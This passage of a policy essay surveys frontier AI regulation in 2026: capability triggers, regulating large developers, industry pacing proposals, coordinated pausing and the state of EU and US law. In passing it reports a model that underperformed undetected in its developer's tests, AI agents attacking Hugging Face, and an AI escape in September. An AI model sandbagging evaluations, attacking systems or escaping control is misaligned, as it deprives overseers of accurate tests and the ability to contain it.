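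Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that a government with more power to regulate will misuse it. For this reason they left broader emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Two months after their essay appeared, the Commerce Department used existing powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing a standard. This supports the objection, but also shows that a government may restrict AI even if it has little capacity to test it. Better tests might have allowed a narrower order.

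**Capability triggers.** Lawmakers can also decide in advance which test results will trigger which duties. For example, if trials showed that a model greatly improved novices' success at making a pathogen, its developer would have to keep the weights private. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which adds safeguards as models reach set thresholds, already work roughly like this within their own companies. To make such rules law, governments would first need reliable tests, agreed pass marks and testers whom the developer doesn't choose.

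Capability triggers are appealing because people need to agree only on what to do if a danger appears, not on how likely it is. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) caution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and what evidence would show a model has them. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Astra's ability to underperform undetected in OpenAI's tests is another reason not to rely on test results alone.

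Lawmakers have often used training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, but it is a poor one. SB 1047, which was vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below those thresholds but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1. Winter and Bullock suggest letting an agency update the definition of a covered model, which it can do faster than a legislature.

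**Regulating large developers.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals, because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a pharmaceutical company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

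This approach covers internal deployment, which both main strategies handle badly. A covered developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities in any model it is training or using, and on how it guards against disloyal staff and protects its research secrets. Regulators would not have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long dealt with that tactic in banking and labour law.

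Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. They could range from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences that nuclear power plants face. The main gap, which Toner identified, is that companies well below $1 billion can offer a dangerous capability once it becomes cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in resilience. Rules on possessing models with such capabilities might help, but they would threaten personal liberty and probably wouldn't work for long without other countries' cooperation.

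| Approach | What it requires now | What would bring stricter measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Short delay** | Developers hold back open versions; governments build defences | A forecast that a dangerous capability is coming |
| **Radical optionality** | Reports, audits, expert staff and secure weights | A clear, intolerable risk to safety or national security |
| **Capability triggers** | Reliable tests with agreed pass marks | A model that reaches a set threshold |
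| **Regulation of large developers** | At least disclosure by companies above a spending limit | A new law or rule, since the framework leaves the duties open |

Spending and test results work well together as criteria for regulation. Lawmakers could use a company's spending to decide whether it must test and report, and the test results to decide whether it faces restrictions. A small company would then have few duties unless its model crossed a threshold, though someone would still have to test the model to find out.

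### Slowing the frontier by agreement

In July 2026, people inside AI companies proposed a different approach, which was to control how fast the frontier advances. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch. The number soon passed 1,200. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains that they wanted the US government to help develop the means to slow AI in case it became necessary, and were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately.

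Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

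His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training and safety practices day to day. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

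Pacing, which would lengthen the time between generations of models, fits neither of the two main strategies. It could leave the same companies building models and the same customers buying them. It is also milder than the halt MIRI proposes, since development would continue. But it might still concentrate power, because an agreement among today's leading developers about how fast to advance could shut out new competitors.

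The main obstacle to a slowdown, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. The same is true of countries. If rivals don't join, a slowdown can't delay the frontier by more than the leaders' head start. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while their rivals continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans have made six months of progress and the rivals twelve, so the lead is gone and the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. Slowing to three-quarters speed makes the lead last two years, but still delays the frontier by only six months.

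Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. That is longer than most measured lags of Chinese open-weight models, although those probably understate the gap in the hardest skills. The example is also too pessimistic in one way, because followers copy from leaders and would probably slow down somewhat too. This explains why Amodei combines pacing with a form of nonproliferation. He wants tighter limits on chips for China, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

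Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. A cap on training compute would not limit gains from better methods, and a cap on test scores might encourage developers to hide what their models can do. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow only releases, and the most advanced systems could still speed up AI research inside the companies.

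The pauses of 2026 show the limits of restraint by a single company. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and suspended more work after the escape of 20 September, but it chose both the reasons for stopping and the conditions for resuming. *Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would make such pauses more predictable through what is in effect an industry-wide capability trigger. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, other developers would learn of the result and pause too, and they would resume only once adequate precautions were in place.

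Amodei had a commercial interest in the debate, since Anthropic was already a leading AI company and was preparing to go public. Critics also doubt that he asks for enough. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and considers even Anthropic's best safety practices woefully inadequate. Neither the US nor the Chinese government, whose support would matter most, was receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

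### What the law covers at the end of 2026

Most laws written specifically for frontier AI require disclosure. They put few direct limits on building or releasing a model:

| Measure | What it mainly regulates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Disclosure, and risk management for the most capable models | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk uses** | Use | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
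| **California's SB 53** | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **US chip export controls** | Building, by foreign developers | In force |
| **June 2026 executive order** | Release | Voluntary |
| **White House accord** | Companies' internal controls | Voluntary |

The European disclosure rules are the most demanding. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act, a developer writes a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it, and sends some of this to the European AI Office. The act's definitions still centre on models, so companies often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one with separate legal requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses now take effect later.

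California and New York require large developers to publish their safety policies. Winter and Bullock point out that this mainly requires what the companies were already doing voluntarily. The main duties under California's SB 53 fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year, so the law uses both a model-based and a company-based trigger. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's starting date.

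Protecting whistleblowers makes sense whichever danger proves larger, but current protections are patchy. SB 53 adds protection for employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing or managing those risks. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a model like Mythos Preview to the public without warning would probably have been legal in April 2026. An employee who reported such a plan might therefore not have been reporting a violation of the law. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who tell the government about substantial and specific dangers. The European Union now protects people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no EU law.

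Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the White House accord of 29 September covers companies instead of particular models. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company under commercial pressure could stop complying.

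In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Zvi reports that Amodei presented them as a minimum and opposed any broad federal ban on state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock think a single federal standard would eventually work better than separate state laws. But Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), and if it overrode the state laws before agreeing on a replacement, the United States could lose most of its mandatory disclosure for years.
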